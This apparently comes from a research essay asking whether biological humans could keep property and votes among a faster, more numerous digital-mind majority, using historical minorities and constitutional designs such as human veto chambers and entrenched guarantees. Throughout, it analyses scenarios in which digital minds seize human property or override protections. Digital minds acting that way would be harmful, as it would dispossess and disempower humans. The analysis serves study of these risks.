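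Retired humans would meet few of these conditions. Digital minds could copy most human skills, and shares and land are easy to seize. But the peace in these ports outlasted the Muslim trading advantage by more than two centuries, because people had meanwhile formed mixed associations, specialized in different crafts and learned to trust each other. Humans and digital minds who worked together for a few decades might form similar habits. It is hard to say how long these habits would last, because at a speed ratio of 1,000, digital minds would experience two centuries in about ten weeks.

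### Wealthy minorities in Uganda, Indonesia and India

Jha contrasts the Muslim traders with South Asians in East Africa and Chinese in Indonesia. Both minorities had business networks that were much harder for outsiders to enter, and both suffered repeated attacks.

About 80,000 people of South Asian descent lived in Uganda in the early 1970s. They made up around 1% of the population and are often said to have earned a fifth of the national income, or about 25 times as much per person as everyone else. On August 4, 1972, the dictator Idi Amin gave those without Ugandan citizenship 90 days to leave. Officials then rejected the papers of many who thought they were citizens, and most of those whose citizenship was recognized left too.

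The refugees could take little more than a suitcase and about £50. Amin's government took over 5,655 businesses, farms and estates and gave nearly all of them to individuals, including many soldiers and political allies. Britain admitted around 27,000 refugees because many held British passports, but it could not save their property.

Ugandan manufacturing fell by about two-thirds by 1979. As with War Communism, it is hard to separate the effects of expropriation from those of war and misrule, but the country clearly lost people who knew how to run its shops and sugar mills. This did not deter Amin, because the losses were spread over all Ugandans while the gains went to people he needed to keep loyal. Fear of being next did not deter these people either, since Asians had owned nearly all the big private businesses and few powerful Africans had similar property to lose. From 1986 President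 Yoweri Museveni invited the Asians back, and his government returned many properties in the 1990s. Some families rebuilt large companies about 20 years after losing them.

Chinese Indonesians have suffered smaller losses, but more often. They make up at most a few percent of the population. A widely repeated estimate, probably too high, is that they held 70% of the country's private corporate wealth in the 1990s. In 1959 the government banned foreign citizens, most of them Chinese, from running shops in rural areas, and more than 100,000 people left for China.

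Suharto, Indonesia's dictator from the late 1960s, closed Chinese schools and kept Chinese people out of almost all high offices, but he made a few Chinese businessmen enormously rich. They were convenient partners because they could not turn their money into political power and depended on him for protection. That arrangement collapsed in the Asian financial crisis. In May 1998, days before Suharto resigned, rioters looted and burned Chinese shops and homes in Jakarta and other cities. More than 1,000 people died, many of them looters trapped in burning shopping centers, and an official inquiry confirmed dozens of rapes, mostly of Chinese women.

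Tens of thousands of Chinese Indonesians fled abroad, at least for a while. The Salim family, the richest of Suharto's partners, lost control of its bank and gave the state stakes in more than 100 companies to cover the bank's debts. But the state did not confiscate the property of Chinese Indonesians as a group. Later governments repealed most of the discriminatory laws, and Chinese Indonesian families, including the Salims, are still among the country's richest.

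India's Parsis have kept their wealth with much less trouble. They descend from Zoroastrians who came from Iran over 1,000 years ago, and they grew rich in shipping, cotton and steel. The 2011 census counted 57,264 of them, which was about one Indian in 21,000 and roughly half as many Parsis as in the 1940s. They are therefore an unusually close match for a small, rich and shrinking minority of biological humans.

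Independent India took some Parsi businesses. It nationalized the Tata family's airline in 1953 and 14 large banks in 1969, including one founded by a Parsi. But these laws applied to owners of every religion, and the government paid compensation. When a Parsi shareholder, Rustom Cooper, challenged the bank law, the Supreme Court struck it down in 1970, partly because the compensation was inadequate. Parliament then nationalized the banks again, with a fixed payment for each. Tata companies continued to grow and bought the airline back in 2022.

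Shared law probably protected the Parsis because much larger groups relied on it too. Most big Indian companies belong to Hindu and Jain families, so a precedent for robbing Parsis would have worried people with a lot of influence. Assadi's argument therefore seems to hold only if the minority and powerful members of the majority live under the same laws and own the same kinds of property. The Parsis' charitable giving may also have helped. Charitable trusts own about two-thirds of the Tata group's holding company, so seizing it would take money from hospitals and universities.

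### Elites that had lost their role

Uganda's Asians were still useful when they lost their property. Japan's samurai, France's nobles and Britain's landlords are more like retired humans, because each group kept an income it had gained in an earlier period after others had taken over much of its work.

**Japan.** The samurai were hereditary warriors who, with their families, made up about 5% of Japan's population. Their lords paid them stipends, mostly in rice. After 1868 a new central government took over the payments, which made up about a third of its spending. Meanwhile, a conscript army made the warriors unnecessary. In 1876 the government replaced all the stipends with bonds. About 313,000 people received bonds worth between 5 and 14 years of their stipend, with the best terms for the poorest.

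| | Value of the bonds | Interest | Yearly income compared with the stipend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest stipends | 5 years of stipend | 5% | 25% |
| Smallest stipends | 14 years of stipend | 7% | 98% |

The poorest samurai nominally kept 98% of their income, but that income was tiny, and officials had already cut many stipends sharply. The largest group of samurai received bonds worth about 415 yen on average, which paid 29 yen a year, much less than a laborer earned. The price of rice roughly doubled by 1880, so the interest bought half as much. Rice became cheap again a few years later, but by then many samurai had sold their bonds. Former lords did far better because a quarter of their enormous incomes was still a lot of money, and they put much of it into a new national bank.

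Around 30,000 samurai joined a rebellion in 1877, and the conscripts defeated them within eight months. The government still paid interest on the bonds and had redeemed them all by 1906. Many of its leaders had been samurai, and thousands of other samurai found work as officials, police and teachers. A digital government would have less sympathy for retired humans unless it included brain emulations, and those humans might not be able to find other work.

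**France.** In 1789, nobles lost their tax privileges and the dues that peasants owed them. The revolutionaries finally abolished the dues without compensation in 1793. Revolutionary courts executed about 1,200 nobles, at most 1% of all nobles. Around 16,000 fled, and the state confiscated and sold their land.

The historian Robert Forster estimated that French revolutionaries seized only about a fifth of all noble land. Relatives and agents bought some of it back, Napoleon returned part of what was still unsold, and in 1825 the restored monarchy gave the exiles and their heirs bonds with a face value of nearly a billion francs. According to figures published by Piketty, nobles accounted for about half of the very largest fortunes left at death in Paris in the 1780s, a quarter around 1800 and more than 40% by the 1840s. Their share then fell to about 10% by the early 20th century, without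 another confiscation. Industry and finance had gradually created new fortunes, which reduced the nobles' relative position more lastingly than the Revolution had.

**Britain.** In the 1870s about 7,000 families owned roughly four-fifths of the land in the British Isles. Cheap grain from America then cut their rents, and wider voting rights reduced their political power. In 1894 Parliament began taxing large estates when their owners died, at a top rate of 8%. The top rate reached 40% in 1919 and 80% in 1949. An estate taxed at 40% every 30 years has to grow by 1.7% a year, after the owner's expenses, to stay the same size, and one taxed at 80% has to grow by 5.5%.

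Many landed families sold land, demolished houses they could no longer afford or gave them to the National Trust, a conservation charity. From 1903, the state in Ireland lent tenants the money to buy their farms and paid landlords a 12% bonus for selling. Nobody drove the landlords out, and those who planned well could pass property on early or put it in trusts. The writer Guy Shrubsole estimated in 2019 that the aristocracy and gentry still owned about 30% of England. The richest had usually kept land in London, where values soared.

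An inheritance tax would be a serious threat to biological humans in a mostly digital country. Digital minds need not grow old, so a tax that applied equally to everyone could still fall almost entirely on humans. A fairer law would tax all wealth at regular intervals instead of at death.

### Tasmania and how much conquerors take

Assadi thinks even conquerors rarely take everything. The British let some Indian royal families keep their lands. On AXRP, Assadi adds that members of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles because they made Mexico easier to run. Assadi also says the Mongols considered killing the people of northern China and turning their fields into pasture, but Yelü Chucai, an adviser to the khan, persuaded them to tax the population instead.

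These are good examples of restraint, but they offer little comfort to people whose work has no value. Yelü Chucai argued that living farmers would pay more in taxes than their land was worth as pasture. If the farmers had produced nothing, the Mongols would have chosen pasture. The Spanish likewise spared nobles who could help them govern, while disease, war and forced labor killed most of Mexico's indigenous population over the next century.

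Assadi considers Tasmania the clearest case in which taking everything was rational. Rising seas cut the island off from the Australian mainland about 12,000 years ago. In Assadi's account, its small population gradually lost most of its technology and had no authorities the British could negotiate with. The British killed most of the Tasmanians in a short war and moved the rest to another island, where they gradually died out for reasons nobody fully understands.

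Historians agree that Tasmania lost almost all of its Aboriginal population after British settlement. When settlement began in 1803, the Aboriginal population was an estimated 3,000 to 15,000. Sheep farmers spread across the hunting grounds, and by 1830 there were about a million sheep. In the Black War, from the mid-1820s to the early 1830s, Aboriginal people killed more than 200 colonists, and colonists killed far more of them. By 1835 nearly all the survivors, about 200 people, were in exile on Flinders Island. Only 47 were alive when the government moved them again in 1847.

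But historians dispute much of Assadi's explanation. Tasmanian Aboriginal people lived in several nations with recognized leaders, and the colonial agent George Augustus Robinson talked with those leaders from 1830 on to end the fighting. The historian Henry Reynolds argues that they agreed to leave in return for promises that the government then broke. In 1846 a group of survivors petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they had given up their country under an agreement with the governor, George Arthur. Arthur later regretted that Britain had not made a treaty at the start. So negotiation was possible, but the colonists had little reason to keep their promises once the Aboriginal people could no longer fight.

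There is little evidence that Tasmanians could not make fire, and several researchers reject the claim. The deaths among those exiled to Flinders Island are also fairly well understood. Influenza, pneumonia and tuberculosis killed most of the exiles, who lived in poor housing with bad food and water. The Tasmanians did not die out completely. On AXRP, Assadi acknowledges that some people descend from Aboriginal women and seal hunters. Others trace their ancestry to Fanny Cochrane Smith, who was born on Flinders Island in 1834 and had 11 children. Some claims of descent are disputed, but about 30,000 people in Tasmania identified as Indigenous in the 2021 census.

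The law matters most for Assadi's argument, because Assadi describes conquests like this one as encounters between groups with no common legal system. Yet the British officially regarded Aboriginal people as subjects of the Crown, with the protection of its courts. Around 1830 Governor Arthur had picture boards made to show that a colonist would hang for killing an Aboriginal man, just as an Aboriginal man would hang for killing a colonist. But no colonist was ever hanged for this. Aboriginal witnesses could not testify because courts did not accept their oaths, and colonists' land titles depended on ignoring Aboriginal claims.

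This is compatible with Assadi's view that humans would be safer if they had long shared a property system with digital minds. But formally being subject to the same law is clearly not enough. Humans would need to be able to bring cases, give evidence that courts believed, and win against powerful digital minds.

### Comparing the cases

The table simplifies a lot, especially for groups whose position varied from town to town.

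| Group | Was it useful? | Could it leave? | Did it have an outside protector? | Did it share the majority's law? | What did it lose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jews in plague-era towns | Yes | Sometimes | The Pope, with little effect | Partly, with a separate status | Attacks or expulsions in 47% of towns studied |
| Jews in the Russian Empire | Yes | Yes, many emigrated | No effective one | Partly, with many restrictions | Lives and property, in waves |
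| Muslims in medieval Indian ports | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, Muslim rulers | Varied | Little, with few riots |
| Asians in Uganda | Yes | Yes | Britain, for people but not property | Yes, until 1972 | Almost everything, with some returned later |
| Chinese in Indonesia | Yes | The rich could | No effective one | Partly, with discrimination | Lives, shops and homes, but most large fortunes survived |
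| Parsis in India | Yes | Yes | Not after 1947 | Yes | Some companies, with compensation |
| Samurai | Less and less | No | No | Yes | Up to 75% of stipend income, and more through inflation |
| French nobles | Less and less | Yes | Foreign monarchs | Yes, after losing their privileges | About a fifth of their land, and their dues |
| British landlords | Less and less | Yes | No | Yes | Much of their land, over about a century |
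| Aboriginal Tasmanians | Not to most colonists | No | London, with little effect | Only on paper | Nearly all their land and most lives |

A minority's usefulness was a poor predictor of whether it kept its property. Uganda's Asians were more useful than French nobles but lost a much larger share of what they had. Having somewhere to go saved many lives, but it rarely saved land or shops, and it may have made expulsion easier. Outside protectors mostly failed to protect property.

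The best predictor among these cases seems to be whether influential members of the majority would feel threatened by the same treatment. French peasants and merchants who had just bought land wanted secure titles, and so did British industrialists. In Uganda and Tasmania, the people in power could take everything from one group without calling their own property rights into question. This supports a narrower version of Assadi's argument. Humans should be safest when their property is mixed in with that of powerful digital minds, and in serious danger if digital minds see human property as a separate category.

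Even the luckier groups rarely kept their relative position. They stayed comfortable for generations while others got richer, and investors who earn less than the market should expect the same.

### Limits of the comparison

Ten cases are too few to establish a general rule, and these were not chosen at random. Disasters attract more attention than quiet survival, so a list of famous minorities will make the past look more dangerous than it was. The Chinese in Thailand and Swedish speakers in Finland, for example, have mostly kept their property since the Second World War. But groups that conquerors destroyed completely may have left no records, which would bias the list in the other direction. A different choice of cases could also change the conclusion about law. India's former princes and Zimbabwe's white farmers had constitutional promises that governments later broke.

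The causes are also hard to separate. The samurai, the French nobles and the British landlords had all recently governed their countries and belonged to the same people as the majority. They had relatives, friends and former servants among those who replaced them. These advantages may explain their mild treatment better than shared law does. The four statistical studies separate causes better because they compare many towns or districts, but they measure violence rather than how much property people kept over a lifetime.

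All of these groups still had useful skills, whereas humans might one day have none. A samurai could teach, and a noble could manage a farm. Uganda and several medieval towns invited their victims back because they wanted those people's skills. Digital minds might never have a reason to regret robbing humans, because they might never need human skills.

All these majorities were human, so they could marry into the minority, convert it, or pity it. They also believed rumors about poisoned wells and held ethnic hatreds that better-informed minds might not share. Assadi argues that wars of extermination usually come from irrational ideology, which would make digital minds less dangerous than people if they were more rational. But rational self-interest protected minorities only when robbing them would have harmed the majority, and a majority that thought faster and planned better could probably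 rob them with less harm to itself.

Finally, no human majority controlled every country, so some minorities could flee abroad. Ugandan Asians rebuilt their lives in Leicester and Toronto, and French nobles waited in London and Koblenz until it was safe to return. If digital minds came to dominate every country, biological humans would have nowhere else to go.

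## Votes and constitutional guarantees for a human minority

Humans who could not escape a digital majority would have to live under its laws, so voting rights would matter a great deal. A constitution could give humans extra votes or a veto, or prevent ordinary legislation from overriding some of their rights. Small human minorities have had protections of both kinds. India's former princes kept theirs for almost 22 years, and white South Africans have kept theirs for more than 30.

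### What happens with one vote per mind

Suppose every mind had one vote and a copy cost $1 an hour to run. About 155 million Americans voted for president in 2024. Somebody could match their votes by running 155 million copies of one reliable supporter for an hour on election day, which would cost $155 million. That is about 1% of what candidates, parties and outside groups spent on federal elections that year.

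If one faction copied itself to win a vote, its opponents could do the same, and the side with more hardware would win. A faction of fast minds might not need to buy more hardware, because each mind could slow down to human speed and use the spare capacity to run extra voters until the polls closed. Votes would be roughly proportional to computing budgets, so humans with 0.01% of the world's wealth could expect about 0.01% of the votes. Most digital minds would also lose influence, because they could not afford many copies.

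Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, societies must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the production of such minds. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) warns that letting artificial legal persons vote would give extra votes to whoever controls them. Corporations already pose a small version of this problem. Newark, Delaware, used to let companies that owned property vote in some local referendums, and in 2018 one property manager voted 31 times on behalf of 31 companies.

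It may also be unclear how many voters there are. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, ask how many votes a system should have if it can split into identical copies and merge them at will. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, finds both obvious answers unsatisfactory. A mind with one vote per copy could multiply its votes by splitting just before an election and merging afterwards, but if all the copies shared one vote, those that went on to live separate lives would each have almost no say.

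### Other ways to count votes

If eight billion humans lived among a trillion digital minds that ran 1,000 times faster and were all copies of 1,000 originals, the rule for allocating votes could give humans nearly all the power or almost none.

| Voting rule | Human share of the vote |
|---|---|
| Votes in proportion to experienced time | 0.0008% |
| One vote per mind | 0.8% |
| Half of all votes for each group | 50% |
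| One vote per original, shared with its copies | 99.99999% |

The first rule is less strange than it looks. In *Ideas wanted*, an online discussion about democracy among brain emulations, one participant points out that a four-year term lasts 40 years for a mind running at ten times human speed, which might justify giving it more votes. Another replies that because speed costs money, this would give the rich more power.

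Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. This would remove any reason to make copies for an election, but if a billion digital minds shared one vote, each would have only a billionth of a vote. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as an original. A company could train a billion slightly different models from scratch and claim a full vote for each, so the official who ruled on such claims could decide elections.

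A version from the online discussion treats children like copies, so parents share their votes with them. This would slowly disenfranchise humans, because they die. Suppose a couple with two votes gives half of their voting power to their two children. When the parents die, the family has one vote left, and after five generations have died, it has a sixteenth of a vote. A digital family whose members never died would keep both votes. To prevent this disparity, the rule would have to let people leave their votes to their heirs.

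New minds could instead wait before they vote, as human children do. The wait would have to be measured in calendar time, because a digital mind running 1,000 times faster than a human would experience 18 years in under a week. If a million digital minds doubled every year, they would outnumber eight billion humans after 13 years. An 18-year wait would delay their voting majority until year 31. By then, fewer than one in 200,000 digital minds would be old enough to vote, and each of the others would experience the full wait as 18,000 years. Participants in the discussion also doubt that waiting would make copies vote differently from their creators, because designers could build minds whose opinions never change.

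A more exotic proposal would replace elections with a leader built from memories that every citizen contributes. Someone who had been poor could contribute memories of poverty. The builders would remove duplicates, so a million copies with the same past would count for little more than one. But the builders would have enormous power.

Any of these rules would need penalties for illegal copying. Bostrom and Shulman suggest limiting the political power of copies that someone mass-produced illegally, which would remove the incentive to make them but would also punish the copies for what their creator did. One participant would instead punish the creator, by transferring all the creator's rights and property to the illegal copy. Another asks what happens if there are 100 copies. Each would get a hundredth of one person's property, which might be too little to live on.

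### Property without votes

Digital minds could also have property rights but no vote. Salib and Goldstein, who would let AIs own property and make contracts, take no firm position on whether AIs should vote. They see voting partly as a way of dividing government money, where one group's gain is another's loss, so it would do little to create the gains from trade that they rely on to keep the peace. But AIs without votes could not stop humans from taxing away everything they earned. Salib and Goldstein reply that foreign companies and immigrants often can't vote either, and few governments tax them that heavily because they would lose the benefits of trading with them.

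In Qatar, a small minority of citizens governs foreign workers, who make up roughly nine-tenths of residents. But the state can deport workers who cause trouble, and most of them have a country to go back to. A human minority could not deport a digital majority that ran the power stations and the police.

Rich AIs can also influence elections in which they cannot vote. If AIs owned 99.99% of all wealth and spent a thousandth of it on political persuasion, they would spend ten times humans' total wealth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) presents a case for letting digital people own property, make contracts and sue, but warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power.

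Withholding the vote from digital minds therefore seems most useful early on, while they are few and humans still control the government. Later, a tiny minority would be governing a huge and much more capable population that had the means and a reason to end the arrangement.

### A human chamber with a veto

A parliament could have one chamber elected by all minds and another elected only by humans, with certain laws needing the approval of both. Digital minds could not gain influence over elections to the human chamber by copying themselves.

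The scope of the veto would be hard to set. A veto that covered only human property would still let the majority ruin humans by changing the climate or the currency, while one that covered everything would let a fraction of 1% of the population stop the rest from governing themselves. Delay would also be a problem, because a human chamber that took a month to study a bill could keep fast digital minds waiting for decades of their own time. If the law instead treated silence as consent after a day, the majority could get bills through by submitting more than the chamber had time to read.

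The majority could also try to gain control of the human chamber by persuading or paying its members, or by passing a law that counts brain emulations as human and then making a billion of them. To prevent this second tactic, the constitution itself would need to define "human voter", and the human chamber would have to approve any change to that definition.

The United States had a minority veto of this kind before its Civil War. Politicians tried to keep the number of slave and free states equal, so that the South could block laws in the Senate even as the North's population grew faster. According to the *American Civil War Project*, a Stanford research site, this "balance rule" assured the South that the national government would not harm slavery. Most Northerners did not try to, since an attack would have hurt them and could not have succeeded. But Congress had to extend the balance whenever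 the country expanded. It did so in 1820 and 1850 but later failed, and war followed in 1861.

A human veto would have the same problem if digital minds settled space, because each new settlement would have to accept it. The American case also shows that a veto can protect something terrible. If humans used theirs to keep digital minds as property, the digital majority would have good reason to compare humans to slaveholders.

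### Fixed shares of power in Lebanon

Lebanon has tried to fix each group's share of power regardless of how large the group is. Under an unwritten agreement from 1943, the president is always a Maronite Christian, the prime minister a Sunni Muslim and the speaker of parliament a Shia Muslim. Christians also received six seats in parliament for every five Muslims received, because a 1932 census had found a small Christian majority.

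Lebanon has not held a census since, largely because the results could upset the arrangement. By the 1970s Muslims were almost certainly in the majority, and many of them wanted a larger share of power. This demand, the presence of armed Palestinian groups and interference by other countries all helped cause the civil war that began in 1975. The war lasted 15 years and killed more than 100,000 people. The agreement that ended it gave Christians and Muslims equal numbers of seats and moved much of the president's power to the cabinet.

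Lebanon's Christians now make up perhaps a third of the population but still have half of the seats in parliament. Fixed shares have protected them quite well from losing political power as their share of the population shrank, but have also led to frequent deadlock. Parliament could not agree on a president between October 2022 and January 2025, for example.

Humans would be asking for much more than Lebanese Christians, who have about one and a half times their proportional share of seats. Humans with half of the votes in the earlier example would have 63 times their proportional share. Lebanon's groups also had militias and foreign allies, so each could make it painful for the others to abandon the deal.

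### Making guarantees hard to change

A constitution could entrench humans' rights instead of giving humans a share of power. Entrenching a right means making it harder to change than ordinary law, most simply by requiring a supermajority, such as two-thirds of the votes. This protects humans only as long as they and their allies have more than a third of the votes. With one vote per mind, the humans in the table would have 0.8%.

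A guarantee is much stronger if changing it requires the consent of the protected group. Under the American constitution, no state can lose its equal representation in the Senate without its consent. Wyoming, with fewer than 600,000 people, has as many senators as California, with 39 million. The consent requirement must also apply to its own repeal. Otherwise the majority could repeal it first and then change the guarantee.

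Some constitutions put certain principles beyond amendment. In 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's government the power to make laws on its own. The vote met the two-thirds requirement, but only after the authorities had jailed or driven out the Communist members. Article 79(3) of West Germany's 1949 constitution is meant to prevent a repetition. It forbids any amendment that affects the basic principles of human dignity and democracy or the country's division into states. The list does not include property, so a clause for humans would have to name everything it was meant to protect. Article 146 also allows the German people to replace the whole constitution.

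Courts can also strike down amendments when the constitution has no clause explicitly limiting what can be amended. In 1973 India's Supreme Court decided by seven votes to six that Parliament may not destroy the constitution's "basic structure", and it has since rejected several amendments on this ground. Within days of the decision, the government passed over three senior judges who had ruled against it and made a more sympathetic colleague chief justice. The doctrine did not protect the right to property, which Parliament removed from the list of fundamental rights in 1978.

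### How long constitutions last

Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton estimate in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* that more than half of national constitutions written since 1789 do not last 20 years. In later work, they put the chance of lasting 50 years at 19%. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) estimate in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions* that half of democratic constitutions fail within 16 years. If that risk stayed constant, only about 3% would last for an 80-year human life. If politics also sped up 1,000-fold, half would fail within six days.

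People can keep their property even when they lose their constitution. France has had more than a dozen constitutions since 1791, but the definition of ownership in its civil code has not changed since 1804. Most owners wanted to keep that rule whatever form the government took.

Elkins and his co-authors also found that constitutions tend to last longer when they are fairly easy to amend, because people can adapt them to new conditions instead of replacing them. A digital society would probably change very quickly, and if unamendable clauses stopped it from adapting its constitution, it might discard the whole document, including the protections for humans. It may be safest to entrench a few short guarantees and leave the rest easy to amend.

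### Payments to India's former princes

A constitution can also remain in force after one of its guarantees is lost. When Britain left India in 1947, more than 500 princes ruled about two-fifths of the subcontinent's land under British supervision. Those who joined India gave up their states in exchange for tax-free pensions for life, with payments to their heirs. The constitution of 1950 guaranteed these payments.

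The pensions cost about 48 million rupees a year by 1970, a tiny part of the national budget. But they were unpopular in a poor country, and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi promised to end them. In September 1970 the lower house of Parliament passed a constitutional amendment to abolish them. In the upper house, 149 members voted for it and 75 against, a fraction of a vote short of the required two-thirds majority.

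The president then issued an order that stopped recognizing the princes as rulers. The Supreme Court struck the order down in December. Gandhi called an early election, won a large majority and passed a new amendment in December 1971 that abolished the pensions. The Supreme Court upheld the amendment in 1993.

A supermajority rule and an independent court delayed the princes' loss by about 15 months. The princes could bargain when India needed their signatures, but by 1970 they had handed over their land and armies. Humans would face a very similar commitment problem. The case also suggests that a low cost does not make a guarantee safe. Humans who own 0.01% of everything might be easy to afford, but India could easily afford the princes too and still ended their guarantee.

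Many of them kept palaces and other private property after losing the pensions, and some opened hotels or won seats in Parliament. The amendment took away a privilege that nobody else had, so other property owners had little reason to feel threatened.

### White settlers in Zimbabwe

Zimbabwe's white minority had stronger protection on paper. At independence in 1980, whites made up about 3% of the population and owned more than a third of the land. The constitution, negotiated in London in 1979, reserved 20 of the 100 seats in the lower house for them for at least seven years. For ten years, the state could take farmland for resettlement only if the land was underused, and it had to pay promptly in money that the owner could take abroad. Changing this rule during those ten years required the votes of all 100 members.

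Both protections held until they expired. Parliament abolished the reserved seats in 1987 and weakened the property clause in 1990. Large-scale seizures began ten years later, when President Robert Mugabe was losing popularity. In February 2000, voters rejected a draft constitution that would have let the state take farms without paying for the land. Within weeks, supporters of the ruling party started occupying white-owned farms, and Parliament passed much the same rule as a constitutional amendment. Over the following years, the state took nearly all of the roughly 4,500 white-owned farms.

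Courts could not stop Zimbabwe's farm seizures. After the Supreme Court ruled against them, the government pushed out the chief justice and appointed more judges, and the enlarged court approved the seizures. In 2008 an international tribunal for southern Africa ruled that the program discriminated by race. Zimbabwe ignored the ruling, and the region's governments later suspended the tribunal. In 2020 Zimbabwe agreed to pay $3.5 billion for buildings and other improvements on the farms, but by 2025 it had paid only a small part.

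The expiry dates gave everyone a convenient time to reopen the deal, which is a good reason to leave expiry dates out of a guarantee for humans. But a longer term might not have helped once the government was willing to replace the judges.

### Why a majority might obey its own constitution

Dragu and Polborn recount that Jean Bodin, Thomas Hobbes and John Austin thought law could not limit a government, because the government would have to bind itself. A digital majority that makes the laws, appoints the judges and commands the police can likewise ignore any guarantee it has written.

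The political scientist Barry Weingast argues in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997) that constitutions last when leaders find it in their own interest to obey them. Leaders will obey if they expect several groups to act together against a violation, even one that harms only one of the groups. Acting together is difficult because the groups have different interests and may disagree about what counts as a violation.

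Suppose a government wants to seize human property worth 3 units. It can survive resistance from either humans or digital minds, but not from both. Each group that resists loses 1 unit. Humans would accept that loss to save 3 units, but only if digital minds joined them. Digital minds lose nothing in the seizure, so they have no immediate reason to resist.

Digital minds have a reason to resist the seizure of human property if it makes their own property less safe. If they own property worth 100, resisting is worthwhile if allowing the seizure would raise their risk of losing everything by more than one percentage point. The government could raise that threshold to two points by offering them a third of what it took from humans. Assadi relies on the same fear of losing one's own property, but that fear is not enough unless each digital mind also expects the others to resist, since those who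 resisted alone would bear the cost and achieve nothing.

A written guarantee can help people coordinate by serving as a focal point. "The state must pay the market price before it takes land" is much more useful than "the state must treat humans fairly", because everybody can see when the government breaks it. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) similarly treats legal order as a coordination problem. People are more likely to punish the same acts if they all rely on one recognized authority, such as a court, to decide which acts are wrong.

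Weingast's main historical example is England in the 1680s. When Charles II attacked the towns and offices that his Whig opponents controlled, the rival Tories let him. His successor, James II, then turned on the Tories as well. The two parties joined forces to replace him in 1688 and wrote a list of things no future king could do. The agreement held because each party had learned that the king could use the same methods against it.

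Constitutions are also more stable when less is at stake in politics. Weingast and Sonia Mittal argue that people support coups when they fear for their property and safety, so a stable constitution has to limit what governments can threaten. *The Stability of Constitutions*, a Law & Liberty summary of their work, notes that the median country has violent political change about once every eight years. Their *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* (2013) finds that American democracy could sustain itself by about 1800, except on slavery. For digital minds, the comparable question might be whether anyone may own, copy or delete them. If the constitution left that open, digital minds would have little reason to defend the rest of it.

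### South Africa's property clause

South Africa is the most encouraging of these cases. White South Africans gave up control of the government in 1994, after negotiating constitutional protection for property. They now make up about 7% of the population, and a government audit in 2017 found that they held 72% of individually owned farmland.

Section 25 of South Africa's 1996 constitution protects property owners of every race. It lets the state take property in the public interest, which includes land reform, but requires "just and equitable" compensation. The amount depends on the market price and other factors, such as how the owner's family acquired the land.

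In December 2021 the government tried to amend the clause to allow expropriation without compensation. The amendment received 204 votes to 145 but needed 267 to pass. Since the 2024 election, the three largest parties that have called for such expropriation have held a total of 256 seats, 11 too few. The clause remained unchanged in 2026.

Ordinary law has moved closer to what the amendment would have done. In January 2025 President Cyril Ramaphosa signed an act that allows just compensation to be zero in some cases, such as when an owner has abandoned the land or is leaving it unused only to profit from rising prices. Opponents challenged the act in court. No mass seizures like Zimbabwe's have followed, but the act shows how a legislature can change how much protection a constitutional guarantee gives without amending its text.

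South Africa's property clause has probably lasted partly because it also protects many people who aren't white farmers, including Black homeowners and anyone with money in a bank or pension fund. India's princes, by contrast, had a privilege that no one else shared. The clause also allows some land reform, so the majority can pursue it without violating the constitution. But 30 years is not very long, and the government still needs white South Africans' work and taxes, while biological humans might provide neither.

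### Who would act for humans

Humans could raise the alarm about a violation but probably could not stop it. If they took a week to notice one, digital minds running 1,000 times faster would have had the equivalent of 19 years to get used to it. Humans would therefore need digital allies to help stop violations.

Brain emulations are the obvious candidates for allies of biological humans, but it is hard to say how long their attachment to humans would last. After one calendar year, an emulation running 1,000 times faster than a human brain would have lived through a thousand subjective years, and many of its colleagues might never have met a biological human.

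Digital minds that owned the same kinds of property as humans would have a more durable reason to help protect them, and so would any digital minority that feared similar treatment. People could also design digital minds to defend human rights, though somebody would have to keep later generations of these minds loyal.

Others think that even well-written rights might not survive such a large difference in power. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* suggests that people keep bargains partly because they evolved among rough equals who could retaliate. The philosopher John Rawls thought that justice applies among people who are similar enough in power that none can dominate the rest. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that this condition would hold between humans and minds that can copy themselves and live indefinitely.

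This is a serious objection to any guarantee that relies on humans being able to punish violations. It is weaker against Weingast's account, which requires only a balance of power among the groups that might defend the rule. Humans could be as weak as the residents of a small Swiss canton and still be protected, as long as digital minds remained divided into several strong groups that distrusted one another. If one group came to dominate, humans would lose this protection, and so would everyone else.

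### Whether human privileges are fair

Digital minds might find human privileges unjust and refuse to defend them. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines Emma, an AI with a mind much like an ordinary adult's. Emma has to follow society's rules but cannot vote, own property or choose to sign a contract. The article argues that this plausibly wrongs her, because a rational agent has a strong interest in having a say in the arrangements that affect her.

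Bostrom and Shulman propose two principles against discrimination. Both concern beings that function in the same way and have the same conscious experience:

- **Substrate non-discrimination:** such beings have the same moral status even if one runs on a computer and the other on a brain.
- **Ontogeny non-discrimination:** they have the same moral status even if they came into existence in different ways, for example by birth and by copying.

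Under these principles, an exact emulation of a woman matters as much as she does. A law that gave her a vote and a pension but gave the emulation neither, purely because it was digital, would be hard to justify.

But Bostrom and Shulman point out that equal moral status does not always require equal treatment. A doctor with one dose of a lifesaving drug may give it to a younger patient, who has more years to gain. Parents may favor their own children, and people have special duties to those they have made promises to. A law could therefore limit the votes of minds that are easy to copy, since copying creates a problem that human birth does not. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reach a similar view by a different argument. They think that an AI with a sense of justice and its own idea of a good life would be a person even if it felt nothing, but that its rights might have to differ greatly from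 those of humans.

Shulman and Bostrom compare humans to white rhinos, the British royal family, the elderly and the disabled, all of whom most people accept paying to support. The comparison is a good argument for giving humans a basic income, medical care or a livable climate, especially if these cost the majority very little. It is a much weaker argument for giving them a veto, because pensioners have one vote each, rhinos have none, and Parliament could abolish the monarchy by passing an ordinary law.

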